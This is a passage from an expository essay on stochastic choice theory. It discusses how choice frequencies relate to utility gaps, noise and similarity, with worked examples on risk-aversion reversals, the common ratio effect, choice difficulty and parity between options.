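In one experiment, people preferred gamble A to B 59 per cent of the time and B to C 72 per cent, but A to C only 51 per cent. In their review, Rieskamp and colleagues present this as a violation of strong stochastic transitivity, but 51 is also lower than 59, so it violates moderate transitivity as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because the experimenters asked people how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, and the reviewers converted the answers into choice proportions. He and Natenzon quote the same experimenters' assessment that moderate transitivity often holds, with a few exceptions.

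In 1994, Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini explained the pattern by proposing that when two options are similar in one respect, people give more weight to the other respects. Gambles B and C have similar chances of winning, so the prizes count for more and B seems much better than C. On this account, which doesn't use distances, similarity enlarges the utility gap, whereas in Halff's formula it makes a fixed gap easier to detect.

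### Is strength the ratio or the gap?

He and Natenzon call the whole ratio, (u(A) − u(B))/d(A,B), the strength of preference for A over B. The name fits if strength means consistency, because the ratio determines how often a person chooses A, but it is misleading if strength means how much more she values A than B. Measured by the ratio, the child's preference for the bicycle with the bell over the plain one is 21 times as strong as the preference for the same bicycle over the pony, even though the gap in value, u(A) − u(B), is the same in both cases.

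The gap is a better measure than the ratio of how much more someone values an option, because gaps add up across comparisons. The bell adds 1 to the value of the plain bicycle, which is worth as much as the pony, so the bicycle with the bell is worth 1 more than the pony. The ratios for the same three comparisons are 1, 0 and 0.05, and the first two don't add up to the third. The rectangles support the same conclusion, because the largest exceeds both rivals by the same amount even though the difference is easier to see with one of them.

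The gap also matches what a person would give up for the better option more closely than the ratio does. As with the tea drinker's vouchers, the ratio can be as high as we like even for a trivial improvement, if the options are otherwise alike.

### Can observers separate value from distance?

If strength of preference is the gap in utility, an observer has to recover it from choice frequencies, which depend only on the ratio of that gap to the distance between the options. He and Natenzon show that, with a finite set of options, this is impossible without further assumptions. Choices show which of two options has the higher utility, and sometimes which of two pairs is further apart. For example, if a person usually chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over B more often than A over C, then A must be further from C than from B. But the choices do not fix the sizes of the utility gaps.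 In their proof, He and Natenzon fit every moderately transitive set of frequencies with utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which only encode the ranking.

Letting the distances differ loses considerable precision, even with three drinks. In the earlier example, a person chose tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, coffee over milk 60 per cent and tea over milk 86 per cent. With equal distances, that person had to value coffee at less than halfway from milk to tea, whatever the link function. If the distances can differ, coffee can lie anywhere between the two. Assuming the logistic curve does not restore full precision. On a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1, that curve puts coffee at about 0.23 if the distances are equal, but any value from about 0.05 to 0.40 fits if they can differ.

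One remedy is to compare only pairs whose options are equally similar. Within a nest, nested logit is an ordinary Fechnerian model, so an observer can tell from the listener's choices among Beethoven recordings which pairs differ more in value. To compare one of these value gaps with the gap between Debussy and Beethoven, the observer also needs λ.

The listener's choices among all three recordings could be used to estimate λ. Suppose he chooses Debussy 55 per cent of the time when all three are available, which makes λ about 0.30. He also chooses conductor F over L, another conductor of the same orchestra, 73 per cent of the time. Without correction, the log-odds would imply that his preference for F over L is 2.5 times as strong as his preference for Debussy over F. Multiplying the log-odds for F over L by λ corrects for the similarity of those two recordings, and the preference for F over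 L is then only 0.7 times as strong.

This correction depends on putting the right options in each nest. Rieskamp and colleagues say that researchers assign options to nests in a rather ad hoc way. Gul and colleagues argue that similarity depends on the chooser, since a traveller who cares about colour will not treat a red and a blue bus as duplicates. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) therefore infers similarity from behaviour. It counts two options as similar only if adding a third option to any menu reduces how often each is chosen by the same proportion.

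The correction also assumes that extra options affect choices only through the nests, and the experiment by Soltani and colleagues casts doubt on this. When a third gamble resembled one of the tailored pair without being better or worse than it in both respects, students chose the gamble it resembled less often, but this effect was reliable for only one of the two gambles. When the third gamble was worse in both respects, students chose the gamble it resembled more often. Nested logit cannot explain either shift, because the third gamble was no longer available when the students chose.

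Measuring the options' attributes is another way to separate value from distance. In a manuscript on options described by such measurements, He and Natenzon (2024) add postulates about how people choose between pairs, and show that choices then determine both value and distance uniquely. This result depends heavily on the added postulates, much as a probit model depends on the normal curve, so the resulting gaps in value are only as trustworthy as the assumption that people choose this way.

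## Can a large value gap be told apart from low noise?

Similarity can make choices more reliable without changing what the options are worth. Sleep, practice and time to think may do the same. The probit and logit models represent all these effects with one number, the noise scale σ, and choice frequencies depend only on the utility gap divided by σ.

In the probit model, a person chooses A over B 84 per cent of the time whether the gap is 1 and σ is 1 or the gap is 2 and σ is 2. If we observe more of her choices between A and B, we can estimate the ratio of gap to noise more precisely, but we still can't determine the size of the gap.

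Being unable to separate the value gap from the noise, σ, is a problem only when σ varies between pairs, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens, or between people or occasions. If σ is the same in every comparison, the observer can set it to 1, which only fixes the unit and leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged.

Suppose the tea drinker chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time after a bad night's sleep and 88 per cent after a good one. In the logit model with σ set to 1, the value gap doubles. Sleep may have doubled how much more she values tea, or halved the noise in her choices. Her other choices help a little in telling these apart. If only the noise halves, all her log-odds double, so a preference for coffee over milk that was also at 73 per cent must rise to 88 per cent. If it stays at 73, noise alone cannot explain the change. But if all her log-odds double, she may have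 become either less noisy or twice as sensitive to every difference between drinks, and the model makes the same predictions in both cases.

### Scale in discrete-choice models

Economists and market researchers face this problem when they compare two sets of choices. Their models usually calculate an option's utility from its attributes. For a train journey, the model might subtract 0.04 for each minute and 0.20 for each pound of fare. The software sets σ to 1, so each coefficient is the attribute's importance divided by the noise. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that marketing researchers often overlooked this. Two groups with identical tastes can have different coefficients because one group chooses less consistently.

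Before concluding that tastes differ, a researcher can check whether multiplying all of one group's coefficients by the same number gives the other group's. If the first group's coefficients are 0.04 and 0.20 and the second group's are 0.08 and 0.40, equal tastes and half the noise in the second group would explain the difference. A difference in noise alone could not explain second-group coefficients of 0.08 and 0.20, because only the first coefficient has doubled.

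Later models tried to estimate how much noise varies from person to person. Some researchers had argued that much of the apparent variety in tastes was really variety in noise. Fiebig and colleagues (2010) developed a model that allowed for both, in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, and many users of it have claimed to separate the two. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that these claims are wrong. If α is how much a person cares about each attribute and σ is her noise scale, her choices depend only on

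β = α/σ.

When people differ in how noisy their choices are, their coefficients rise and fall together across people, because a noisy person's coefficients are all small and a consistent person's are all large. Tastes can produce the same pattern. Hess and Train give the example of households buying efficient appliances. Those who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two coefficients rise together. Those who dislike borrowing may want rebates instead, which has the opposite effect. A correlation of 0.3 between the coefficients would combine both effects with any differences in noise, and the researcher could not tell how much each contributes.

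A model with five coefficients has ten correlations between them. The usual form of the generalised model has one noise parameter in place of all ten, so that parameter absorbs whatever correlation exists. A researcher can compare this model with one that estimates all ten correlations separately. If the simpler model fits about as well, noise may be the only source of correlation, or the data may be too sparse to reveal other sources. In its course slides, Choice Modelling Academy (2025) recommends models that allow for differences in scale but likewise cautions that they cannot isolate those differences.

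### Willingness to pay

A common reply is that researchers seldom need utilities measured in units of noise. They want to know how much someone would pay for an improvement, which is a ratio of two coefficients. If saving a minute adds 0.04 to utility and saving a pound adds 0.20, a minute is worth 20 pence. Halving the noise doubles both coefficients, so the ratio is unchanged.

This works only if the noise is the same for both coefficients. Suppose an observer measures the tea drinker's sensitivity to money from her choices between vouchers, and she always takes the one worth ten cents more. Even if we count this as 99 per cent, ten cents produces log-odds of 4.6, while tea over coffee produces only 1.0. Dividing the second figure by the first would imply that she would pay about 2 cents for tea instead of coffee, although she would really pay 30. The estimate is too low because she compares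 sums of money with far less noise than she compares flavours.

It is better to vary the price of tea and leave the choice otherwise unchanged. When tea costs 30 cents more than coffee, she chooses each half the time. The value gap is then zero, so the size of the noise, σ, doesn't matter, provided the noise is symmetric. An observer who never reaches that price has to extrapolate. Suppose the highest surcharge tested is 10 cents, and that having to pay it makes her think harder, which reduces her noise by a fifth. She then takes tea 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 66 per cent that constant noise would give. The surcharge appears to have only half its real effect, so an observer who assumes constant noise concludes that she would pay 60 cents extra for tea, rather than 30.

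Willingness to pay also doesn't establish whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. Two people who would each pay 30 cents for tea have equally strong preferences only if 30 cents matters equally to both.

### Anne, Bob and higher stakes

The confusion between gaps and noise becomes more serious when researchers use choices to measure attitudes to risk. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Po Hyun Sung and Ben Wincelberg give an example with two people, Anne and Bob, who choose between a sure sum and an even-chance gamble with the same average. Both have utilities of a standard form:

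u(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a).

The coefficient a measures aversion to risk, and is 0.8 for Anne and 0.3 for Bob. With this formula, multiplying all the prizes by the same number never changes which option a person prefers. Anne's noise has a variance of 0.5 and Bob's a variance of 1, so their noise scales are 0.71 and 1. In one of the choices, the sure sum is $14 and the gamble pays $6 or $22. Here is how they choose at these stakes and when every prize is tripled:

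| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap at original stakes | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gap divided by noise | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Chooses the sure sum | 64% | 63% |
| Utility gap at triple stakes | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Gap divided by noise | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chooses the sure sum | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more risk-averse than Bob. She plays safe slightly more often than he does at the original stakes, but less often than he does at triple stakes. Sung and Wincelberg call this a reversal, and it also occurs in their two other examples.

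The order reverses because tripling the prizes multiplies Anne's gap by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16, while the noise stays the same. Raising the stakes by about 16 per cent is enough to reverse it. If Anne's noise were lower, the order would still reverse, but at higher stakes. With her noise at a tenth of Bob's, the stakes would have to be about 58 times as high.

In the model, Bob has the larger utility gap at both levels of stakes, but Anne would pay more to avoid the gamble. She would give up $2.02 of the sure $14 before she was indifferent between the remainder and the gamble, and Bob would give up only 75 cents. At triple stakes, these amounts triple to $6.05 and $2.24. By this measure, Anne's preference for the sure sum is 2.7 times as strong as Bob's at both levels.

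In *Stochastically more risk averse*, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox (2008) explains why this can happen. The standard definition of greater risk aversion does not determine the size of a utility gap, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. It does order ratios of gaps, so that with three prizes, the utility gained by going from the worst to the middle one is a larger share of the gain from worst to best for the more risk-averse person.

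Even the claim that Anne is less noisy than Bob depends on the unit. Researchers fix it in several ways, and each of these fits the same choices equally well:

| How the utility scale is fixed | Anne's noise | Bob's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.71 | 1 |
| Same formula without dividing by 1 − a | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Utility of $6 set to 0 and of $22 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Bob is 1.4 times as noisy as Anne under the standard formula and 5 times as noisy under the next, but on the last scale Anne is 2.5 times as noisy as Bob. No choice by either of them could show which of these figures is right.

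Wilcox's remedy, contextual utility, divides the gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. For the choices above, this gives 0.12 for Anne and 0.05 for Bob, whatever the stakes, so with equal noise Anne would always choose the sure sum more often than Bob. In a well-known set of laboratory choices, this model explained and predicted behaviour as well as or better than competing models. However, Sung and Wincelberg cite a later result that reversals can return when the choices involve more than three possible prizes.

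### When are reversals unavoidable?

One might hope to avoid reversals by letting noise vary more freely. Sung and Wincelberg allow each person to have a different link function, and allow σ to depend on the pair of gambles. They require only that similar pairs have similar noise. If A is more risk-averse than B, they prove that reversals are unavoidable if and only if

u_B″(x)/u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. The second derivative u″ measures how sharply the utility curve bends at x. "Unavoidable" means that, whatever noise the observer assigns to A and B, there is some pair of gambles in which A chooses the safer one less often than B does.

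For Anne and Bob, the ratio is 0.375√x, which grows without limit, so no assignment of noise can prevent reversals. The same holds for any two people whose utilities have this standard form but different coefficients. It also holds for the other common form, in which adding the same amount to every prize leaves preferences unchanged. Applying the noise to dollar values instead of utilities would fix the example above, where the safe option is a sure sum, but reversals would remain in choices where the safer gamble also carries some risk.

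The proof works only if similar pairs have similar noise. If people err at a fixed rate whenever they prefer one option, Anne will always choose the safe option more often as long as her error rate is lower. But her choices would then jump from that fixed rate to an even split at exact indifference.

Sung and Wincelberg recommend families of utility functions for which the ratio stays bounded. One is equicautious HARA. A simple version is

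u(x) = ln(α + x),

where α differs between people. Someone with a small α acts as if she had little money to begin with, and so is more averse to risk. In this version, the more risk-averse person always has the larger utility gap between a safer gamble and a riskier one with the same average. With equal noise there are no reversals.

They also recommend sum-power utilities, in which everyone's utility is a weighted average of the same two curves of Anne and Bob's type, and sum-ex utilities, which average two curves of the other common form. People differ only in the weight they give the more risk-averse curve. If Anne's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3, Bob's gap is never more than 3.5 times Anne's, so reversals cannot occur if his noise scale is at least 3.5 times hers. Reversals can still occur if his noise scale is a smaller multiple of hers, so the condition ensures only that some assignment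 of noise avoids them.

These families make the model's predictions more reasonable, but they don't separate value from noise, and the observer still has to assume the shape of the utility curve.

Researchers also disagree about how much reversals matter. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, find that a single noise level suits only a narrow range of attitudes to risk, and that requiring everyone to share one makes their estimated attitudes more alike. They favour letting noise differ between people. They also consider it too strict to demand that the more risk-averse person choose the safer gamble more often in every pair with equal average payoffs.

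There is some evidence that more risk-averse people choose more safely. In *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, Bruner (2007) measured people's attitudes to risk, then gave them ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble with the same average payoff. About 76 per cent of the risk-averse subjects and 96 per cent of the very risk-averse ones chose the safer gamble at least seven times. We would expect this if reversals were uncommon. But the standard model also allows the more risk-averse person to choose more safely when little is at stake, so a more direct test would follow the same people from small stakes to large ones.

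### Estimating noise from a ladder of alternatives

An observer can sometimes compare how noisily a person values two options by offering each against the same series of improving alternatives, such as a sure sum that rises in steps. Mosteller and Nogee used only the point where a person's choices split evenly, but how quickly her choices change around that point shows how noisy the comparison is. If they change more gradually for another gamble over the same sums, she seems to value that gamble with more noise.

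Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, used this method to check whether each gamble has a fixed amount of noise. One gamble offered a 25 per cent chance of £40, and the other, safer gamble offered either a 90 or a 65 per cent chance of £10. Students compared each gamble with sure sums of £4, £6, £8 and £10, and with a 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent chance of £60. They repeated every choice at least three times.

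The long shot appeared noisier than the safer bet on the ladder of sure sums, but the safer bet appeared noisier on the ladder of chances of £60. If noise depended only on the gamble, the same one would have appeared noisier on both ladders. Each gamble seemed noisier when the alternatives were less like it, which is consistent with the effects of similarity.

The experiment used the proportions of students who chose each option, and differences in taste could also make those proportions change gradually. Butler and colleagues show that variation in risk attitudes, between people or within one person over time, could produce the same pattern. The safer bet's value changes less with risk attitude when the alternative is a sure sum, while the long shot's changes less when the alternative is even riskier. In either case, the observer cannot measure a gamble's noise once and use the result for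 every comparison.

### Do people violate expected utility, or only the noise assumption?

Assumptions about noise also affect which theory of choice appears to be right. Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice*, compared expected utility theory with more general alternatives. They found that whether expected utility looked adequate depended on whether they let the noise differ between questions. But their erratum under the same title (Buschena and Zilberman, 2008) reported that a programming error had produced wrong numbers and that some of the mistakes affected the interpretation. Their finding is therefore weak evidence by itself.

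Other researchers had encountered the same difficulty. Two influential 1994 papers tried to identify the best theory of risky choice but made different assumptions about errors. Harless and Camerer assumed that people err at the same rate in every question, while Hey and Orme added noise to the difference in value between the options. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared the two approaches on the same data to see which described errors better.

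The common ratio effect, a famous objection to expected utility theory, shows how much can depend on noise. Someone chooses between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $40, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Both chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of what they were in the first, so under expected utility theory she should prefer the $30 option both times or the $40 option both times. Many people instead take the sure $30 in the first choice and the chance of $40 in the second.

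Noise can produce this pattern in a person whose underlying preferences obey expected utility theory. Suppose the utility gap between her options is one noise unit in the first choice and a quarter of a unit in the second. If the noise is the same both times, the probit model predicts that she will take the $30 option 84 per cent of the time in the first choice and 60 per cent in the second. She will switch from $30 to $40 in 34 per cent of cases and from $40 to $30 in only 10 per cent. An observer who expected noise to produce equal numbers of switches in each direction would wrongly reject expected utility.

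A different assumption about noise removes this bias. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) models a person whose utility for each prize varies from one occasion to the next. When the chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original level, the value gap and the effect of that variation both shrink to a quarter. Their ratio stays the same, so the two frequencies should be equal.

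Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a test that works under either assumption. A person passes if they take the $30 option more than half the time in both choices or in neither. The person above passes because 84 and 60 are both above 50. If the noise is symmetric, changing its size can bring a frequency closer to one half but cannot move it to the other side. Choice frequencies can therefore show the direction of each preference, which is all the test needs, without distinguishing a large gap from low noise.

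This test detects a common ratio effect in 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments and the reverse effect in 7 per cent. An earlier survey had counted 78 per cent of the same experiments as consistent with the effect. Some of the apparent violations may therefore have come from noise, although a more demanding test will also miss some genuine ones. The results also depend on which gambles people face. In newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, which covered a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the test detects the effect and its reverse in 10 per cent of cases each.

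## Does an even split mean equal value or doubt about which option is better?

When a person chooses one option more than half the time, the frequency can at least show which one she prefers, but an even split does not. In a Fechnerian model, an even split means that the two options have equal utility, because any difference would lead her to choose the better one more often. However, people may also split evenly when one option is much better and they cannot tell which.

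Suppose a café sells the same water in bottles with blue or green caps, and the tea drinker takes each colour half the time. Later she falls ill and has to choose between two treatments. One would spare her twenty days of illness and the other would do nothing, but she has no idea which is which. If she faced this choice repeatedly and never learned the result, she might well take each treatment half the time too.

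The two splits differ in what a wrong choice costs. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, express the average payoff from a choice as the value of the worse option, plus the gap multiplied by the probability of picking the better one. Compared with always picking the better option, the average loss is therefore

gap × probability of picking the worse option.

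For the treatments, this comes to ten days of illness. For the bottles, it is zero whichever she takes. With the $10.00 and $10.10 vouchers, unlike the treatments, her choice is consistent but little is at stake. She takes the larger voucher almost every time, and even if she took the smaller one once in a hundred choices, her average loss would be a tenth of a cent.

An observer who assumed the logit model with constant noise would misjudge which choice probabilities go with the largest average losses. In that model, the average loss is zero at an even split and highest when the chooser picks the better option 78 per cent of the time.

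In one sense, she values the treatments equally. Given what she knows, each offers an even chance of avoiding twenty days of illness, so both have the same expected value. The treatments differ from the bottles in how much more information would be worth to her. Learning which treatment works would save her ten days of illness on average, so she should be willing to pay a good deal to find out, while learning more about the bottles would be worth nothing to her.

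### A noisy impression of which option is better

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model this kind of doubt directly. In the 2025 version of their model, a choice between x and y has three steps:

1. Before comparing the options, the chooser has no reason to think that either is better.
2. She forms an impression s = D + ε/√τ. Here D is +1 if x is better and −1 if y is better, ε is a random draw from a standard normal curve, and τ is the ease of comparison.
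3. She takes x if s is above zero and y if it is below.

If x is better, she picks it whenever ε is above −√τ. The probability that she picks the better option is therefore

Φ(√τ).

When τ is 0, 0.25, 1 and 4, she picks the better option 50, 69, 84 and 98 per cent of the time.

In Thurstone's model, she perceives the size of the utility gap with some random error. Here she perceives only which option is better, and the size of the gap does not affect her impression. An observer who fitted the probit model to her choices, with σ set to 1, would report a utility gap of √τ, but that number would measure how easy the comparison was.

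The gap can still matter indirectly, because Shubatt and Yang assume that τ rises with the ratio of the gap to the distance between the options, as in Halff's formula. They add a definition of distance for each of three kinds of choice. When options have several features, the distance is the sum of the differences in value on each feature, regardless of which option each difference favours. The gap is what remains after differences in opposite directions cancel. If one option is at least as good on every feature, nothing cancels, and the ratio is at its maximum of 1 however small the gap is. The $10.10 voucher is therefore as easy to choose over the $10.00 one as a $100 voucher would be.

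For lotteries, we line up the outcomes of each from worst to best and average the differences in utility. One of Shubatt and Yang's examples compares two options with a gamble that pays $20 with a 20 per cent chance and otherwise $3.20. The figures below assume that utility is proportional to money, and the last column uses the curve from their simulations, frequency = 1 − ½√(1 − ratio).

| Option compared with the $20 gamble | Gap | Distance | Ratio | Chosen over the $20 gamble |
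|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $27, otherwise $3 | $2.44 | $2.74 | 0.89 | 83% |
| $9 for certain | $2.44 | $6.84 | 0.36 | 60% |

Both options are better than the $20 gamble by the same amount, but the first is easier to choose because its only drawback is small. It pays 20 cents less than the gamble over the lowest three quarters of outcomes and more over the rest, while the sure $9 pays $11 less over the top fifth. For payments at different dates, the distance depends on the total each option has paid by each date.

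Under this theory, an exactly even split still means equal value, since τ is zero only when the gap is zero. A nearly even split may occur despite a large gap if the options differ even more in other ways. The theory does not cover the treatments, where the difficulty comes from missing facts instead of trade-offs, or the bottles, whose gap and distance are both zero. It also cannot describe someone who can see that two very different options are equally good, because a gap of zero implies that she is as unsure as she can be.

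An even split should also be easier to change if it comes from doubt. Suppose she cannot compare x with y, but can see that y beats a third option z. This is some evidence that y is good, so in the model she becomes more likely to choose y than x. Someone who knew that x and y were equal would have no reason to favour y. The students in Soltani and colleagues' experiment behaved more like people in doubt, since adding a clearly worse third gamble made them more likely to choose the one it resembled.

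### Harder comparisons, more mistakes

Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on three sets of choices. In one, people chose between hypothetical phone plans for a customer whose data usage they knew, and earned more if they saved the customer money. There was a right answer, but finding it took some arithmetic because each plan had between two and four kinds of cost. The researchers collected about 37 choices on each of 662 pairs of plans.

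When one plan was better in nearly every respect, people picked the wrong one about 5 per cent of the time. People both made mistakes and changed their answers on repeated pairs more than four times as often for the hardest comparisons as for the easiest. Controlling for the difference in cost did not change these patterns, so the hard comparisons were not just those with little at stake.

Another set covered payments of $1 to $40 at dates up to two years away. The third combined existing data on more than a million decisions across nearly 10,000 choices between lotteries. These choices have no right answers, so Shubatt and Yang counted a choice as an error if it went against the preferences that best fitted the whole group. For dated payments, the error rate rose from about 5 per cent for the easiest comparisons to 50 per cent for the hardest.

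The 50 per cent figure calls for caution, because an unusually patient person may choose correctly by her own standards and still count as mistaken by the group's. Also, when the gap is close to zero, the "worse" option is almost as good as the other. But the results were similar when the researchers estimated each person's preferences separately. People also contradicted themselves more often on the harder problems, which differences between people cannot explain. Still, the phone plans are better evidence that doubt differs from equal value, because the researchers knew which plan was cheaper and by how much.

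### Consistency, confidence and good choices

Chambers and colleagues show that consistent choices do not always mean a person understands her options, even if hard comparisons make people inconsistent. They compare three measures: how random a person's choices are, how confident she is that she picked the better option, and how good her choices are on average. Even if two of the measures improve, the third can get worse.

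One of their examples works like a choice between two envelopes. One envelope contains $1 and the other a lottery ticket with a 2 per cent chance of winning $100. If the envelopes have no labels, someone who cares only about average winnings picks at random. She wins $1.50 on average and is 50 per cent sure that she has the better envelope. If the envelopes have labels, she takes the ticket every time and wins $2 on average. Her choices are now perfectly consistent, but she is only 2 per cent sure that the ticket will pay more than $1.

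In another example, the options differ by 1 unit half the time and by 10 units the other half. Suppose a person gets better at spotting the small differences, picking the better option 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, but slightly worse at spotting the large ones, falling from 49 or 50 per cent to 48. Her choices become less evenly split in both cases, and her average confidence rises from about 70 to 71.5 per cent. Yet her average payoff falls from 2.925 to 2.875, because each of the few mistakes she adds loses her ten times as much as each one she avoids.

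Consistency is a safer guide if a person picks the better option at least half the time in every situation. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under this condition, someone whose choices become less random in every situation does at least as well on average as before. Shubatt and Yang's model and the Fechnerian models meet the condition. The person in the last example does not, because she picks the better option less than half the time when the difference is large.

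Confidence is a safer guide when an experimenter pays people only for being right, as in judging which of two weights is heavier. Average confidence then equals the average payoff. This does not hold when the payoff depends on how much better the chosen option is, so findings about confidence in judging weights may not apply to choices between goods.

### Neither better nor equal

In all these examples, one option is better or the two are equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be on a par, which means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

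The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Ruth Chang's comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it seems wrong to call them equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small improvement can't make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Other philosophers hold that such pairs are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them.

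The main argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal is the small-improvement argument. Luce published an early version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument runs as follows:

- Neither career is better than the other.
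- A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
- The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
- Therefore the original careers are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

An observer can look for the same pattern in choice frequencies. The person chooses law and music equally often, almost always chooses the improved legal career over the original, and still chooses the improved legal career and music almost equally often. The child with the pony and two bicycles behaved this way, and no Fechnerian model can account for this pattern.

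The result depends on why she split evenly in the first place:

| Reason for the even split | Choice after a small improvement to one option |
|---|---|
| She sees that the options are equally good | Always takes the improved option |
| She knows nothing about which is better | Always takes the improved option |
| Each option seems better on some occasions | Still splits almost evenly |
| She applies different standards on different occasions | Still splits almost evenly |
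| The options are on a par | May still split evenly |

The test therefore doesn't distinguish the bottles from the treatments. Adding a cent to one of the treatments slightly raises its expected value, so the tea drinker should choose it every time, just as she would choose a bottle with a cent attached. Her response is the same even though choosing the wrong treatment would mean twenty days of illness.

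Asking what payment she would accept to switch treatments does not distinguish equal value from doubt either. Chambers and colleagues prove that this amount, measured in utility, is twice what a person gains by using her information instead of choosing at random. The tea drinker has no information about the treatments, so she would switch without payment. Her willingness to toss a coin is also a poor guide. Messerli and Reuter note that tossing a coin seems reasonable when options are equally good, but it is also as good as any other method when she cannot find out which treatment works.

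If a small improvement leaves the split almost even, we can infer that she does not recognise the options as equal, but we cannot infer parity. In Shubatt and Yang's model, one career may be better, but the comparison is hard and a higher salary adds too little to make it easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to the philosophical argument, that one career may be better or the two equally good without our knowing it. Some philosophers reply instead that "better" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

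An even split may also arise because a person reaches clear but opposite verdicts on different days. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) describe two candidates for a university post, one with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, the other with 40 and 7. They argue that research and teaching have no common scale of value, so a selector choosing between only these two must judge by one standard or the other. If she thinks about research half the time and teaching the other half, she will choose each candidate equally often without ever being unsure. Raising the first candidate's citation score to 63 would not change this split. Her choice frequencies then measure how often she uses each standard. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that no common scale exists, and they support their view mainly by arguing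 that it makes puzzling patterns of choice less surprising.

Two options can be on a par without being chosen equally often. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. A person who prefers music can therefore rationally choose it every time. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason to choose it again. An observer who saw a frequency of 100 per cent could easily mistake it for a large gap in value.

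### Asking people how sure they are

Choices alone can't distinguish equal value from doubt about which option is better, so researchers have also asked people how sure they are. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) study people's doubt about which decision is best for them given what they know, as distinct from doubt about how a lottery will turn out. A person can be certain that a lottery ticket is worth $8 to her without knowing whether it will win.

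In one experiment, 500 people stated the sure sum they valued as much as a lottery. They then said how certain they were, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that sum. They expressed some doubt about 83 per cent of their valuations.

There is reasonable evidence that these answers reflect real difficulty:

- When the same lottery came up twice, people reported similar levels of doubt, with a correlation of 0.70.
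- People who reported more doubt also changed their valuations more between the two occasions, with a correlation of 0.27. The figure was 0.30 in a separate task about judging probabilities.
- People reported more doubt when the researchers made the lotteries harder to evaluate, for example by writing a 10 per cent chance as (7 × 6)/2 − 11 per cent.

The correlations with changes in valuation are modest, although two valuations give only a rough measure of how much a person's valuations vary. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people were also less sure of their choices when the ratio of gap to distance was low.

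Doubt also affected the valuations themselves. When people reported 50 per cent doubt, their valuations responded only a little more than half as strongly to the chance of winning as when they reported none. They valued long shots more and good bets less, so an observer who took their valuations at face value would underestimate how much they preferred a good bet to a long shot. Enke and Graeber leave open whether noise in people's thinking causes this or people adjust their answers because they know they are unsure.

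Asking the tea drinker how confident she is in each choice can distinguish the bottles from the treatments, which the frequencies and the small-improvement test cannot do. Chambers and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. By this definition, she is 100 per cent confident in her choice of bottle and 50 per cent confident in her choice of treatment. But the question needs careful wording, because someone who thinks two options are equally good might answer "50 per cent" when asked whether she chose the better one. Chambers and colleagues also cite evidence that people misinterpret questions about confidence.

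It is less clear how she should answer if law and music are on a par. Neither career is better, so there is no hidden fact for her to be unsure about, yet she may still feel torn and report doubt. Enke and Graeber caution that their question does not identify the source of the doubt. People may misperceive the options, not know their own preferences, or struggle to combine prizes with probabilities, and any of these could produce the same answer.

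A person's confidence about which option is better also doesn't show how much better it is. The tea drinker would be just as unsure which treatment to take if the better one spared her only twenty minutes of illness.

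## What can be inferred when one option is always chosen?

When a person always chooses the same option, we can infer which option she prefers but not how strongly. For example, someone who takes a $10.10 voucher over a $10.00 one every time would also take a $1,000 voucher over the $10.00 one every time. The logit and probit models give no finite difference in value for either choice, because their curves approach 100 per cent without reaching it. In the logit model, the difference in value equals the log-odds, which grow without limit as the probability of choosing an option approaches 1 and fall without limit as it approaches 0.

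### Twenty choices out of twenty

Suppose she takes tea over milk on 20 mornings out of 20. In the logit model with σ set to 1, a gap of g gives this run a probability of

(1 / (1 + exp(−g)))²⁰.

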